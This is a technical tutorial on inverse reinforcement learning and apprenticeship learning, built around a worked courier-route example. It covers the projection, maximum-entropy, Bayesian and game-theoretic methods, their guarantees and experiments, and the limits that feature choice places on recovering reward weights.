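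The courier's three routes can illustrate the method if we leave out discounting and feature scaling. The demonstrator takes route B, so the target is (3, 0). The apprentice starts with route C, at (1, 0). The arrow from there to the target is (2, 0). Used as reward weights, it rewards parcels and gives close passes of pedestrians zero weight, so the best route is A, at (4, 2). The point nearest to the target on the line from C to A is about (2.38, 0.92), a mix that takes route A on 46% of days. The new arrow to the target is about (0.62, −0.92), which also penalises close passes. Route B is best under these weights, and the next step reaches the target exactly.

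With the final weights, one close pass cancels one and a half parcels, and routes A and C tie because the arrow meets the line between them at a right angle. If the apprentice had started with route B, the distance would have been zero immediately, and the method would have stopped with both weights at zero. The apprentice ends up on route B either way, as it should, but the weights depend on where the search began.

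*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes the set of all feature expectations that mixed policies can reach. This set is a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners belong to deterministic policies. For the courier, it is the triangle with corners A, B and C. A weight vector is a direction, and the best policy for those weights is at the corner furthest in that direction. Corner B is furthest for all weights that value parcels and penalize a close pass by at least half the value of a parcel. An apprentice can therefore locate the demonstrator's corner exactly and still know only a wide range for the weights. Locating the corner is enough for the guarantee, which compares policies only in the environment where the demonstrator worked and so doesn't cover the closure of route B.

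Zahavy and colleagues prove that the method is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which minimizes a function over a set by repeatedly moving towards the most promising corner. In an MDP, finding that corner is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so the apprentice can handle the large number of policies without listing the corners.

### How many rounds and how many recordings

Abbeel and Ng prove two theorems, which apply to both methods. Theorem 1 assumes that the observer knows $\mu_E$ exactly. It states that the loop stops after at most

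$$n = O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)$$

rounds. The proof shows that each round shrinks the distance to the demonstrator by at least a fixed factor. With $k = 5$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 1$, that reduction is only a tenth of a percent, and the proof allows for about 3,100 rounds. Zahavy and colleagues remove the logarithm from the formula. They also give a variant that takes "away steps", which reduce the probability of poor policies that early rounds added to the mix. The number of rounds then grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, although the rate depends on the shape of the polytope in a way that they leave for future work to bound. In their tests on a 5 × 5 grid and a driving simulator, this variant approached the demonstrator clearly faster.

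Theorem 2 covers the realistic case, in which the observer estimates $\mu_E$ from $m$ recorded trajectories. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the apprentice's policy is worth at least the demonstrator's value minus $\epsilon$, for every allowed set of true weights, if

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

Let $k = 5$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The largest possible total reward is 10, so the apprentice may fall short by a tenth of that, with a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. The fraction is $10/0.01 = 1{,}000$ and the logarithm is $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$, so the theorem requires about 5,300 trajectories. Halving the permitted shortfall would quadruple the number.

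This number is sufficient, but the apprentice may need far fewer. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each feature and adds up the chances of error. The inequality limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, regardless of how the individual results vary. But if the courier takes route B every day and always delivers three parcels without a close pass, the results don't vary, and one day's recording gives the exact feature expectations.

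Syed and Schapire later proved a bound that in effect replaces the factor $k$ in the formula above with 9, so it is tighter only when there are more than nine features. They believe that their analysis also applies to the projection method.

Brown and Niekum measured how loose this improved bound is, using 200 random navigation tasks on 9 × 9 grids with eight features. After one demonstration, the bound on the projection method's loss was about 143. No policy in these grids can lose more than 20, so the bound was uninformative. It would take 23,146 demonstrations to lower it to 0.94, the bound that Brown and Niekum's own method gave after one. Across their tests, the true loss stayed within their method's bounds about 98% of the time. The method computes its bounds by inferring which rewards make the demonstrator's individual actions likely. This requires a model of how the demonstrator chooses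 actions, and if that model is wrong, the bounds can be too low.

Both of Abbeel and Ng's theorems also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features. If this is only approximately true, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest approximation error.

### The gridworld experiment

Abbeel and Ng first tested their methods on grids of 128 by 128 cells. The agent could try to move in four directions, but 30% of the time the action failed and the agent moved at random. They divided each grid into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells and gave each region an indicator feature. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a reward of random size, and the demonstrator followed the best policy for the resulting reward function.

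Given the demonstrator's exact feature expectations, the projection method converged slightly faster than the max-margin method. Abbeel and Ng plotted 30 rounds, a tiny fraction of the maximum in Theorem 1.

They then varied the number of recorded trajectories and compared the method with three simpler forms of imitation. One copied the demonstrator's action in any state where it had seen the demonstrator, and otherwise acted at random. The other two learned a single rule for each region: one chose actions as often as the demonstrator had there, and the other always took the demonstrator's most common action. The apprentice that matched feature expectations came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few trajectories, far fewer than the direct copier needed. The learners with one rule per region never came close to it, because no such rule can express the demonstrator's policy.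 For 64 features and a shortfall of a tenth of the maximum, Theorem 2 would require about 100,000 trajectories.

Abbeel and Ng also ran a version in which the apprentice knew which regions had rewards, and so which features mattered, but not how large the rewards were. It used only those features and learned from fewer trajectories than the version with all 64.

The conditions were favourable. The true reward was exactly a weighted sum of the features, and the apprentice could solve each MDP exactly. The reported score was that of the best policy on its list, and an apprentice that didn't know the true reward would need help to identify that policy. The comparison with direct copying is still convincing, because a copier has to learn what to do in 16,384 cells, while the matching method has only 64 feature totals to estimate and can plan its own way to the rewarded regions.

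### The driving experiment

In the second experiment, one author drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car moved at a constant 25 metres per second, faster than the rest of the traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 rounds and picked a policy by inspection.

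The lane figures for each driver add up to 1, so they are roughly shares of driving time. These are some of the results:

| Style | Collisions: driver | Collisions: apprentice | Right lane: driver | Right lane: apprentice | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.598 | 0.604 | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.470 | 0.576 | 0.234 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.706 | 0.745 | −0.106 |
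| Right lane, nasty | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.291 | 0.267 | 0.108 |
| Middle lane | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.009 |

The "middle lane" driver ignored other cars, and the "nasty" drivers tried to hit them. In all five cases the apprentice recognisably copied the style, though not always closely. For example, the nasty driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, but its apprentice spent only 32%.

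The learned weights mostly make sense too, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. The weight on collisions is negative for the drivers who avoided them, positive for those who sought them, and near zero for the driver who didn't care. Abbeel and Ng couldn't measure the apprentices' performance because nobody had written down a true reward for any of the styles. But the experiment does show that two minutes of driving can be enough to reproduce a style, at least when a person chooses among the resulting policies.

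### Why the apprentice copies faults

The nasty apprentices illustrate a drawback of the two-line proof, which limits the difference in value in both directions. As Syed and Schapire observe, the apprentice can do neither much worse nor much better than the demonstrator. In their driving simulator, a deliberately bad demonstrator drove slowly, hit other cars 2.23 times per second and left the road 8 times per second. The projection method produced an apprentice with exactly the same figures.

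The demonstrator's faults can be accidental. Suppose the courier really thinks that a close pass cancels the reward for one parcel, so that route B is worth three parcels and route A only two, but carelessly takes route A every other day. The courier's daily average is 3.5 parcels and 1 close pass, worth 2.5 parcels. An apprentice that matches those averages also earns 2.5, although it could earn 3 by taking route B every day. It cannot distinguish close passes made by mistake from ones the courier accepted in order to deliver more parcels.

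When a policy doesn't match the demonstrator exactly, the size of the gap is a poor measure of how bad the policy is. Brown and Niekum recorded 100 steps of safe driving with random lane changes and compared three policies with this demonstration, using the largest gap in any feature. A policy that ignored other cars had a gap of 1.93, and one that tried to hit them had a gap of 4.11. A policy that drove safely but preferred the right lane had the largest gap, 5.51. Some lane feature is active at every step, while collisions are rarer, so preferring one lane produced a larger gap than trying to hit cars. The bound is still correct, since the demonstrator might conceivably have cared only about lanes. It guarantees that a policy with a small gap has a small loss, but a large gap doesn't imply a large loss.

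The apprentice cannot improve on the demonstrator because whenever the guarantee covers a set of weights, it also covers the same weights with their signs reversed. An apprentice with far fewer collisions than the demonstrator would do better if collisions are bad but much worse if the demonstrator likes them, and the guarantee has to hold in both cases. Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method assumes that the observer knows the sign of each weight, so it can produce an apprentice that beats its demonstrator.

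## Estimating the weights from imperfect behaviour

Real couriers don't take the same route every day. Suppose that over 200 days the courier takes route A 49 times, route B 133 times and route C 18 times. An observer who assumes the courier always chooses optimally must conclude that the three routes are equally good. Routes B and C differ only in parcels, so the weight on parcels must be zero. The weight on close passes must then be zero too, which would mean the courier has no preferences.

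That is hard to believe of someone who takes route B two days out of three. If the observer has some theory of how mistakes arise, how often the person takes each route is evidence about the weights.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues also match feature totals. Out of all the distributions over routes that do so, they choose the one with the greatest entropy, $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)$, where $\zeta$ stands for a route. Entropy is highest when the probability is spread evenly. If three routes deliver 1, 2 and 3 parcels with no close passes, and a courier averages 2 parcels a day, each route therefore gets a third. The idea is to favour no route more than the totals require. (If the courier in fact takes the middle route every day, the prediction is poor, even though it matches the average exactly.)

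To maximise entropy subject to the totals, attach a multiplier $w_i$ to the constraint on each feature and set the derivative with respect to each $P(\zeta)$ to zero. The solution is

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{w\cdot f(\zeta)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\zeta} e^{w\cdot f(\zeta)},$$

where $f(\zeta)$ is the list of feature totals on the route. The multipliers act as reward weights. Routes with equal utility are equally likely, and each extra unit of utility makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. If the courier's weights are 1 for a parcel and −1 for a close pass, the utilities of A, B and C are 2, 3 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. These are the frequencies in the 200 days.

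### The gradient for the courier

The observer has to work in the other direction, from the frequencies to the weights. Let $\bar f$ be the average feature totals per day, which are 3.065 parcels and 0.49 close passes. The average log-probability of the observed routes is

$$L(w) = w\cdot\bar f - \log Z(w),$$

and its derivative with respect to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \bar f_i - \frac{1}{Z(w)}\sum_\zeta f_i(\zeta)\,e^{w\cdot f(\zeta)} = \bar f_i - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\,f_i(\zeta).$$

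This is the observed total of the feature minus the total that the current weights predict. If the weights predict more close passes than the courier actually made, the weight on close passes should fall.

Suppose the observer starts by guessing that only parcels matter, with weights (1, 0):

| Route | Utility | Predicted probability | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.705 | 0.245 |
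| B | 3 | 0.259 | 0.665 |
| C | 1 | 0.035 | 0.090 |

The predicted totals are 3.635 parcels and 1.411 close passes, so the gradient is about (−0.57, −0.92). Adding half the gradient to the weights gives about (0.71, −0.46). The next gradient is about (−0.10, −0.30), so $L$ is now nearly flat in the parcel weight, while the penalty for close passes still needs to grow. Further steps lead to (1, −1). $L$ has a single peak, so the starting guess doesn't affect the answer, whereas it did in Abbeel and Ng's projection method.

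The observer can now predict that when roadworks close route B, the courier will take route A on about 73% of days and route C on the rest. An apprentice that plans with the learned weights can also do better than the courier. It takes route B every day, which is worth 3 parcels a day, while the courier's average day is worth 2.575.

Both results depend on the courier's lapses. If the courier had taken route B on all 200 days, the fit would keep improving as the weights grew, so no finite weights would be best. Ziebart and colleagues prevent this with an update that in effect penalises large weights, but the estimated weights then depend partly on the penalty.

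They also depend on the lapses being of the kind the model assumes. Suppose the careless courier alternates between routes A and B but thinks that a close pass cancels out one parcel. In this model, two routes that someone takes equally often must be equally good, so the observer infers that a close pass cancels out only half a parcel. The observer mistakes a lapse unrelated to the courier's preferences for tolerance of close passes.

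### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

A real map has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination and compute, for each point on the map, the sum of $e^{\text{utility}}$ over all the ways of continuing from there. The ratios between these sums give the probability of each turn. A forward pass then uses the turn probabilities to calculate how often a driver is expected to visit each stretch of road, and these visits give the predicted feature totals.

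The calculation is exact only if each action has one possible result. When results are uncertain, Ziebart and colleagues assume that chance has little effect on behaviour. *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014) describes their later version, maximum causal entropy, in which the probability of each action depends only on what the agent has learned by then.

The main test used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, more than 100,000 miles of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The 22 features counted miles by type of road, speed and number of lanes, and turns by type. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, the researchers fitted the weights to a fifth of the trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. They compared the results with the fastest route and with two other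 ways of learning the weights:

| Method | Share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Exponential choice at each turn | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy did significantly better than the others, but the three learned models had similar scores. Learning weights on good features seems to have mattered more than the rule used to choose those weights. The difference was larger in the probabilities given to the drivers' actual routes, where maximum entropy's geometric average was nearly three times that of the turn-by-turn model.

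### A probability for every weight vector

Maximum entropy returns one weight vector, however little data there is. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return a probability distribution over reward functions. The observer starts with a prior $P(R)$ and updates it on each observed action:

$$P(R\mid O)\ \propto\ P(R)\prod_{(s,a)\in O}\frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha Q^*(s,b)}}.$$

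$O$ is the record of behaviour, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the utility, under reward $R$, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. $\alpha$ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. When $\alpha$ is zero, the demonstrator acts at random, and as $\alpha$ grows, the demonstrator's behaviour approaches the optimum. Ramachandran and Amir infer a separate reward for each state, while Brown and Niekum apply the same rule to feature weights.

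In the courier example, the choice of route is treated as a single action and the weight on parcels is fixed at 1. The observer starts out thinking that a close pass is equally likely to be as bad as losing 0, 1 or 2 parcels, then sees the courier take route B ten days in a row. With $\alpha = 1$, the probability of taking route B on any one day is 0.26, 0.67 or 0.84 under the three hypotheses, respectively. After ten days, the probability that a close pass is as bad as losing two parcels has risen to 92%, and the probability that it is as bad as losing one has fallen to 8%.

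Route B is best whether a close pass is as bad as losing one parcel or two, so an observer who assumed perfect behaviour could not use these ten days to decide between the two values. The evidence comes from the absence of mistakes. With $\alpha = 1$, a courier who thought a close pass was as bad as losing one parcel would have taken route A about one day in four. With $\alpha = 5$, the same courier would almost never take route A. The probabilities after ten days are then 52% and 48%, so the observer has learned almost nothing about which value is right.

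So the estimate depends a good deal on $\alpha$, which behaviour alone can't determine, because doubling $\alpha$ and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Brown and Niekum fix the scale by making the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, and choose $\alpha$ separately. Maximum entropy has no such parameter, so the size of its weights also determines how strongly the courier favours routes with higher reward. Changing the weights from (1, −1) to (2, −2) leaves the courier's tastes the same but raises route B's share from 67% to 87%.

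### Using the distribution

An observer who needs a single estimate can use the mean of the distribution, which has the smallest expected squared error, or the median, which has the smallest expected absolute error. An apprentice needs only the mean, because the value of a policy is linear in the reward, so its average value over all the possible rewards equals its value under the average reward. Ramachandran and Amir use this to prove that the best policy for the mean reward also has the smallest expected loss. In the courier's case, the mean penalty is 1.92 parcels with $\alpha = 1$ and 1.52 with $\alpha = 5$. Route C beats route A when the penalty is above 1.5, so the apprentice takes route C in both cases when B closes, though with $\alpha = 5$ the two routes are almost equally good.

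The prior can express general expectations, such as that most states have no reward, or specific ones, such as a reward function the observer already has. In a test on adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior in which similar situations tend to have related rewards. Ng and Russell's original method penalises large rewards, which in effect imposes a prior favouring rewards near zero. Ramachandran and Amir show that, given a full optimal policy, the method returns the most probable reward under one such prior, the Laplace distribution.

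The distribution is too complicated to compute directly, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it with a random walk. At each step, the program changes the reward slightly and recomputes the optimal policy if necessary. It accepts the change if the new reward is more probable, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new reward's probability to the old one's. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the walk converges quickly under a uniform prior if the largest allowed reward shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of states. They regard this condition as harmless because rewards can be rescaled afterwards. But shrinking the rewards with $\alpha$ fixed also makes the assumed demonstrator's choices more random, so for large problems the proof covers only demonstrators who act almost at random.

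The experiments used random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and two imperfect demonstrators. One had stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's method, and led to better policies. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, since Ng and Russell designed theirs for an optimal demonstrator.

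### Mistakes on routes or mistakes at turns

Ramachandran and Amir apply the exponential rule to each action, while the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues applies it to whole routes. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them share their first turn. The maximum entropy method gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action rule makes the driver equally likely to take either first turn, so the route that doesn't share its first turn gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues object that under the action-by-action rule, the best route may be less probable than a worse one merely because it lies in a part of the map with many junctions.

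The choice of rule also affects the estimated weights. Vroman uses the action-by-action rule without a prior and looks for the weights that make the observed actions most likely. If the courier's routes B and C share their first turn, applying this method to the 200 days gives a penalty of about 1.06 parcels for a close pass, compared with 1 under maximum entropy. This gap is small, but more data wouldn't close it, because the two rules treat mistakes differently. Maximum entropy suits a courier who chooses a whole route before setting out, while the action-by-action rule suits one who decides at each corner.

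### A game against the worst-case weights

Syed and Schapire do without a model of mistakes. The observer has to know only the sign of each weight, for instance that parcels are good and close passes are bad. Replace the second feature with minus the number of close passes, so that more of either feature is better. The true weights are then positive or zero, and Syed and Schapire scale them to sum to 1. The apprentice looks for the mixed policy $\psi$ that achieves

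$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\ \min_{w}\ \big[\,w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu_E\,\big].$$

This is a game in which the apprentice picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make that policy look worst compared with the demonstrator's. The apprentice can always secure at least zero, because the value of the game is the same if the opponent moves first, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, and the best policy for any fixed weights is at least as good as the demonstrator's.

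The apprentice can often guarantee more. The courier's 200 days averaged 3.065 parcels and 0.49 close passes. An apprentice that takes route A on 18.5% of days and route B on the others averages 3.185 parcels and 0.37 close passes. It does 0.12 better on both features, so it beats the courier under any weights that reward parcels and penalise close passes, and no other mix guarantees a larger lead. The improvement comes from dropping route C, which is worse than B whenever parcels have any value. An observer who knows that parcels are good can see that the courier's 18 days on route C were mistakes.

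Knowing only the signs of the weights doesn't always help the apprentice improve on the demonstrator. If the demonstrator is the careless courier who alternates between A and B, no mix of routes delivers more parcels with fewer close passes. To improve on this courier, the apprentice would have to know how many extra parcels make up for one more close pass.

The apprentice can't solve the game by listing every policy, so Syed and Schapire use a method called multiplicative weights. All features start with equal weight. In each round the apprentice finds the best policy for the current weights and measures its lead over the demonstrator on every feature, rescaled to a number $\tilde G_i$ between 0 and 1. It then updates each weight by

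$$W_i \leftarrow W_i\,\beta^{\tilde G_i},$$

where $\beta$ is slightly less than 1, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Features on which the apprentice is well ahead lose weight, and those on which it lags gain in relative terms. After $T$ rounds the output is an equal mix of the $T$ policies.

The theorem's bound on the number of rounds grows with $\ln k$, compared with $k\ln k$ for Abbeel and Ng's. Going from 5 features to 500 multiplies the theorem's bound by about 4 and Abbeel and Ng's by more than 200. But the theorem's bound has a larger constant. With 5 features, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 1$, it is about 6,500 rounds, roughly twice Abbeel and Ng's, so it is lower only when there are many features.

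The opponent in this game chooses the weights that leave the apprentice with the smallest lead, so they are not an estimate of the demonstrator's preferences. In the courier's case, these weights are 2/3 for a parcel and 1/3 for avoiding a close pass, so a close pass offsets half a parcel. In the estimate from the frequencies, it offset a whole one.

### Driving without a good example

Syed and Schapire tested the method in their driving simulator, using features for speed, which they assumed was good, and for collisions and leaving the road, which they assumed were bad. One demonstrator drove at top speed, indifferent to collisions, and hit other cars 1.1 times per second. The projection method had the same collision rate, while the game-based apprentice drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. The apprentice couldn't slow down to avoid the remaining collisions, because the true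 reward might have depended only on speed.

The other demonstrator was the deliberately bad driver whose faults the projection method had copied. From this example, the game-based apprentice learned to drive at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road. Almost all the information it needed came from the signs of the features, and the bad driving served only as a standard that was easy to beat.

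The method also works without a demonstrator if $\mu_E$ is set to zero. The apprentice then looks for the policy with the best result under the worst possible weights, and in the simulator it again drove at medium speed without accidents. However, the result now depends on where the observer places the zero of each feature. If the courier's second feature is minus the number of close passes, the worst case is a reward that counts only close passes, so route B, route C and staying at home are equally good. If the feature is instead how many of four possible close passes the courier avoided, the best policy takes route A on a third of days. Both features describe the same preferences, and with a demonstrator the difference would cancel because the apprentice compares its totals with the demonstrator's.

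When the observer isn't sure of a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature reduces the value of the game to zero, and the apprentice goes back to imitating the demonstrator. If the observer assumes the wrong sign, the guarantee no longer applies to the true reward.

### How people judge what another agent wants

People often infer each other's preferences, and one experiment measured these inferences as feature weights. In *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat* (Wise, Charpentier and colleagues, 2023), participants collected coins on a grid of hexagonal cells while a monster moved around it. The monster valued only one of three features: blue trees, red ground or the robot that the participant controlled. It planned its path to that feature and made no mistakes. In one part of the study,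 150 people predicted each of its moves and, after each game, rated on a nine-point scale how much it liked or disliked each feature. Nearly all of them (99.3%) gave more accurate ratings than they would have if they had learned nothing.

Wise and colleagues then asked which method of inference best reproduced the ratings. The simplest models counted features, either in the cells the monster had entered or in the cells ahead of it in its direction of travel. These counts ignore planning, so they mislead when the monster crosses red ground on its way to a tree. They also tend to underrate the robot, because the monster can reach it only once. Another model was a version of maximum entropy. The last, which resembles Ramachandran and Amir's method, calculated how likely the monster's moves would be under different possible sets of weights.

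The Bayesian model fitted the ratings best, with an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.09. The next best model had −0.34, which is worse than predicting the average rating every time. This is decent evidence that people don't just count features, but the Bayesian model still leaves most of the variation between ratings unexplained. The comparison was also unfair to the maximum entropy model. That model is built on the assumption that features stay where they are, so it could not do well when the monster was chasing the robot, and it relies on feature totals in an environment where most cells had no features.

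### Learning from scores

All of these methods have to guess how the demonstrator's behaviour relates to its reward. An observer can avoid this guess by asking someone to score trajectories, whoever produced them, as in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016). If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a trajectory's score should be the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals, plus some error. The observer can then estimate the weights by linear regression, without solving an MDP or knowing what effects the demonstrator's actions have.

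Suppose the courier's employer gives a day on route A a score of 2 and a day on route B a score of 3. Route B has three parcels and no close passes, so a parcel is worth 1. Route A has four parcels and two close passes, so a close pass is worth −1. These two scores determine both weights, including their scale. Scores for B and C would not determine the weight on close passes, because neither route has any. In general, the observer needs at least as many independent trajectories as features.

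Burchfiel and colleagues prove that errors in the scores have a limited effect. Let $\delta$ be the largest scoring error and $\varepsilon$ the largest error in the regression's fit to the scores. A policy planned with the learned weights then loses at most $2(\delta+\varepsilon)$ relative to the truly best policy, as long as both policies' feature totals lie within the range that the scored trajectories cover. If the employer rounds scores to the nearest whole parcel, so that $\delta$ is at most half a parcel, and the regression fits them perfectly, the loss is at most one parcel.

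They tested the method on a satellite image divided into 1,350 squares, with rewards from −10 for trees to 10 for road. They measured the value of the learned policy as a fraction of the best possible value, after shifting all rewards so that the lowest was zero. With 30 random trajectories and scores rounded to only five levels, the policy achieved more than 0.8. When they replaced five terrain features with about 63,000 features taken from the image, a form of regression that favours zero weights still achieved over 0.88 from 30 exact scores. The shift inflates these figures somewhat, since a policy that just stayed on grass would achieve about 0.55.

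The scores in these tests came from the true reward function with noise added, not from people, so they were weighted sums by construction. A human judge may not score this way. For example, an employer might mark down a courier's whole day for one frightening near miss, however many parcels the courier delivered, and no weights on parcels and close passes will fit those scores.

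## What the choice of features shows and hides

The maximum entropy fit to the courier's 200 days gave weights of 1 for a parcel and −1 for a close pass. These weights don't imply that the courier cares equally about parcels and pedestrians, or that another courier with a parcel weight of 0.5 cares half as much about parcels.

### Units and scale

A weight changes whenever the unit of its feature changes. If a courier's weight on distance is −0.5 per kilometre, it is −0.0005 per metre, and the predictions are identical. We therefore can't compare the weights on two features without knowing how far each feature varies. On the courier's three routes, parcels vary by 3 and close passes by 2. If the observer rescales both features to run from 0 to 1, the fitted weights change from 1 and −1 to 3 and −2. Parcels now look more important than close passes, even though one close pass still cancels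 one parcel.

The overall scale of the weights also reflects how carefully the courier chooses. If the fit for a second courier gives 0.5 and −0.5, this courier may care half as much about everything, or may care just as much and make more mistakes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers model travel decisions, points out that the observer can't tell which. We can therefore compare the ratio of the two weights between couriers, but not the weights themselves.

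### Weights that behaviour can't determine

The probability of each route depends only on differences in utility, and therefore on differences in feature totals. Routes A and B differ by 1 parcel and 2 close passes, and B and C differ by 2 parcels. These two differences are enough to determine two weights. To determine the weight of a third feature, the observer would need a fourth route, and even that would help only if differences in the new feature were not a fixed weighted sum of differences in the other two.

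Suppose the third feature is the number of busy crossings, and routes A, B and C have 2, 0 and 0 of them. The numbers of crossings and close passes always change together from route to route, so, as with the fast and slow passes, behaviour determines only the sum of their weights. That sum is −1, so weights of 5 and −6 would fit. A small penalty on the squares of the weights would make the two weights equal, but only because of the penalty. How the sum is split between the weights matters as soon as a route has a crossing with no pedestrians. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right during training, so an agent can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin.

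Other features have the same total whatever the courier does. If every route begins by crossing the same bridge, any weight on bridges fits the courier's choices. A constant reward for each street has no effect if all routes have the same number of streets, but if some routes have more, it rewards riding further. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* therefore treats constant shifts as harmless only when the observer controls for trip length.

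Potential shaping can make a feature look informative when it isn't. Suppose the observer measures how many metres closer to the depot each street brings the courier, in order to describe somebody who wants to get home. The feature is positive on some streets and negative on others. Without discounting, it adds up to zero on any route that starts and ends at the depot. If every route does, the courier's choices are no evidence about the feature's weight. They would be evidence if the courier could finish the day somewhere else.

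*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general limit for models in which the agent chooses at random according to utility. If the transitions and discount factor are fixed, behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the observer also can't determine the rewards of steps that the policy never takes. A short list of features usually removes most of this ambiguity, because few shaping terms are weighted sums of things like parcels and close passes. But it does so by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Another solution is to allow any reward and use a fixed convention to pick one from each set of equivalent rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does this, and warns that the resulting reward may not be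 the agent's own if the agent doesn't choose as modelled.

Observing demonstrators who have the same reward but face different transitions can also help. Shaping terms depend on where actions lead, so a term that has no effect on one demonstrator's behaviour may affect another's. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for two such demonstrators. The $2|S| + d$ unknowns are the value of every state for each demonstrator and the $d$ feature weights. The observer builds a matrix from the two sets of transitions, the discount factors and the features, and can determine the weights if the matrix's rank equals the number of unknowns. The matrix doesn't contain any behaviour, so the observer can check before collecting any data whether a study could determine the weights.

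### Leaving a feature out

Suppose the observer never thought of pedestrians and records only parcels. If the courier takes route B every day and the observer assumes this is optimal, then $3w_1 \ge 4w_1$ and $3w_1 \ge w_1$. The only solution is $w_1 = 0$, so the observer would conclude that the courier has no interest in parcels, even though the courier delivers three a day.

With the 200 days of varied behaviour, the maximum entropy fit looks for the weight that reproduces the average of 3.065 parcels a day. That weight is 0.28 instead of 1. A second observer who records only close passes gets −0.22 instead of −1. Their predictions are as follows:

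| Route | Observed frequency | Parcels only | Close passes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.245 | 0.458 | 0.245 |
| B | 0.665 | 0.345 | 0.378 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.197 | 0.378 |

Both observers match the average of the feature they recorded, but both are badly wrong about route B. If roadworks close B, the first expects the courier to take route A on 70% of days and the second expects 39%. The true figure is 73%, so the first is close, but only by luck. An apprentice that plans with the first observer's weight takes route A every day, even when B is open. Under the courier's real preferences, that is worth 2 parcels a day, less than the 2.575 the courier earns despite the lapses.

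The parcel weight falls because routes with more parcels tend to have more close passes, so some of the dislike of close passes counts against parcels. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In a linear regression, the bias is $\lambda\delta$, where $\delta$ is the true weight of the omitted variable and $\lambda$ is the slope of the omitted variable on the included one (*Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation*, 2025). Suppose the employer scores routes A, B and C at 2, 3 and 1, and the observer fits a straight line to score against parcels. Close passes rise by 4/7 per parcel on average across these routes, and their weight is −1, so the estimated weight of a parcel is $1 - \tfrac{4}{7} = \tfrac{3}{7}$.

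The bias can also go the other way. If the courier chooses between a route with 4 parcels and no close passes and one with 3 parcels and one close pass, the first is better by 2. An observer who records only parcels attributes the whole difference to the extra parcel and gives each parcel a weight of 2. This fit predicts the choices perfectly, so the observer has no reason in the data to suspect a missing feature.

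Omitting a feature that varies independently of the included one doesn't bias a linear regression, but it may still bias a model of choices. Suppose the 3-parcel route takes the courier close to pedestrians on half of days, and the 4-parcel route does on the rest. The courier takes the 4-parcel route on 88% of days when the 3-parcel route is the one that passes close to pedestrians, and on 50% of the other days. That is 69% overall, which gives a parcel weight of 0.8. This weight is too low because the observer mistakes the courier's attention to pedestrians for carelessness about parcels.

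*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records leave out blood pressure, standard IRL leads to the conclusion that B is the better treatment and that the doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time. A maximum entropy fit would give B a higher reward than A for every patient, by $\ln 3$ or about 1.1, although the doctors think B is the wrong treatment for a quarter of them.

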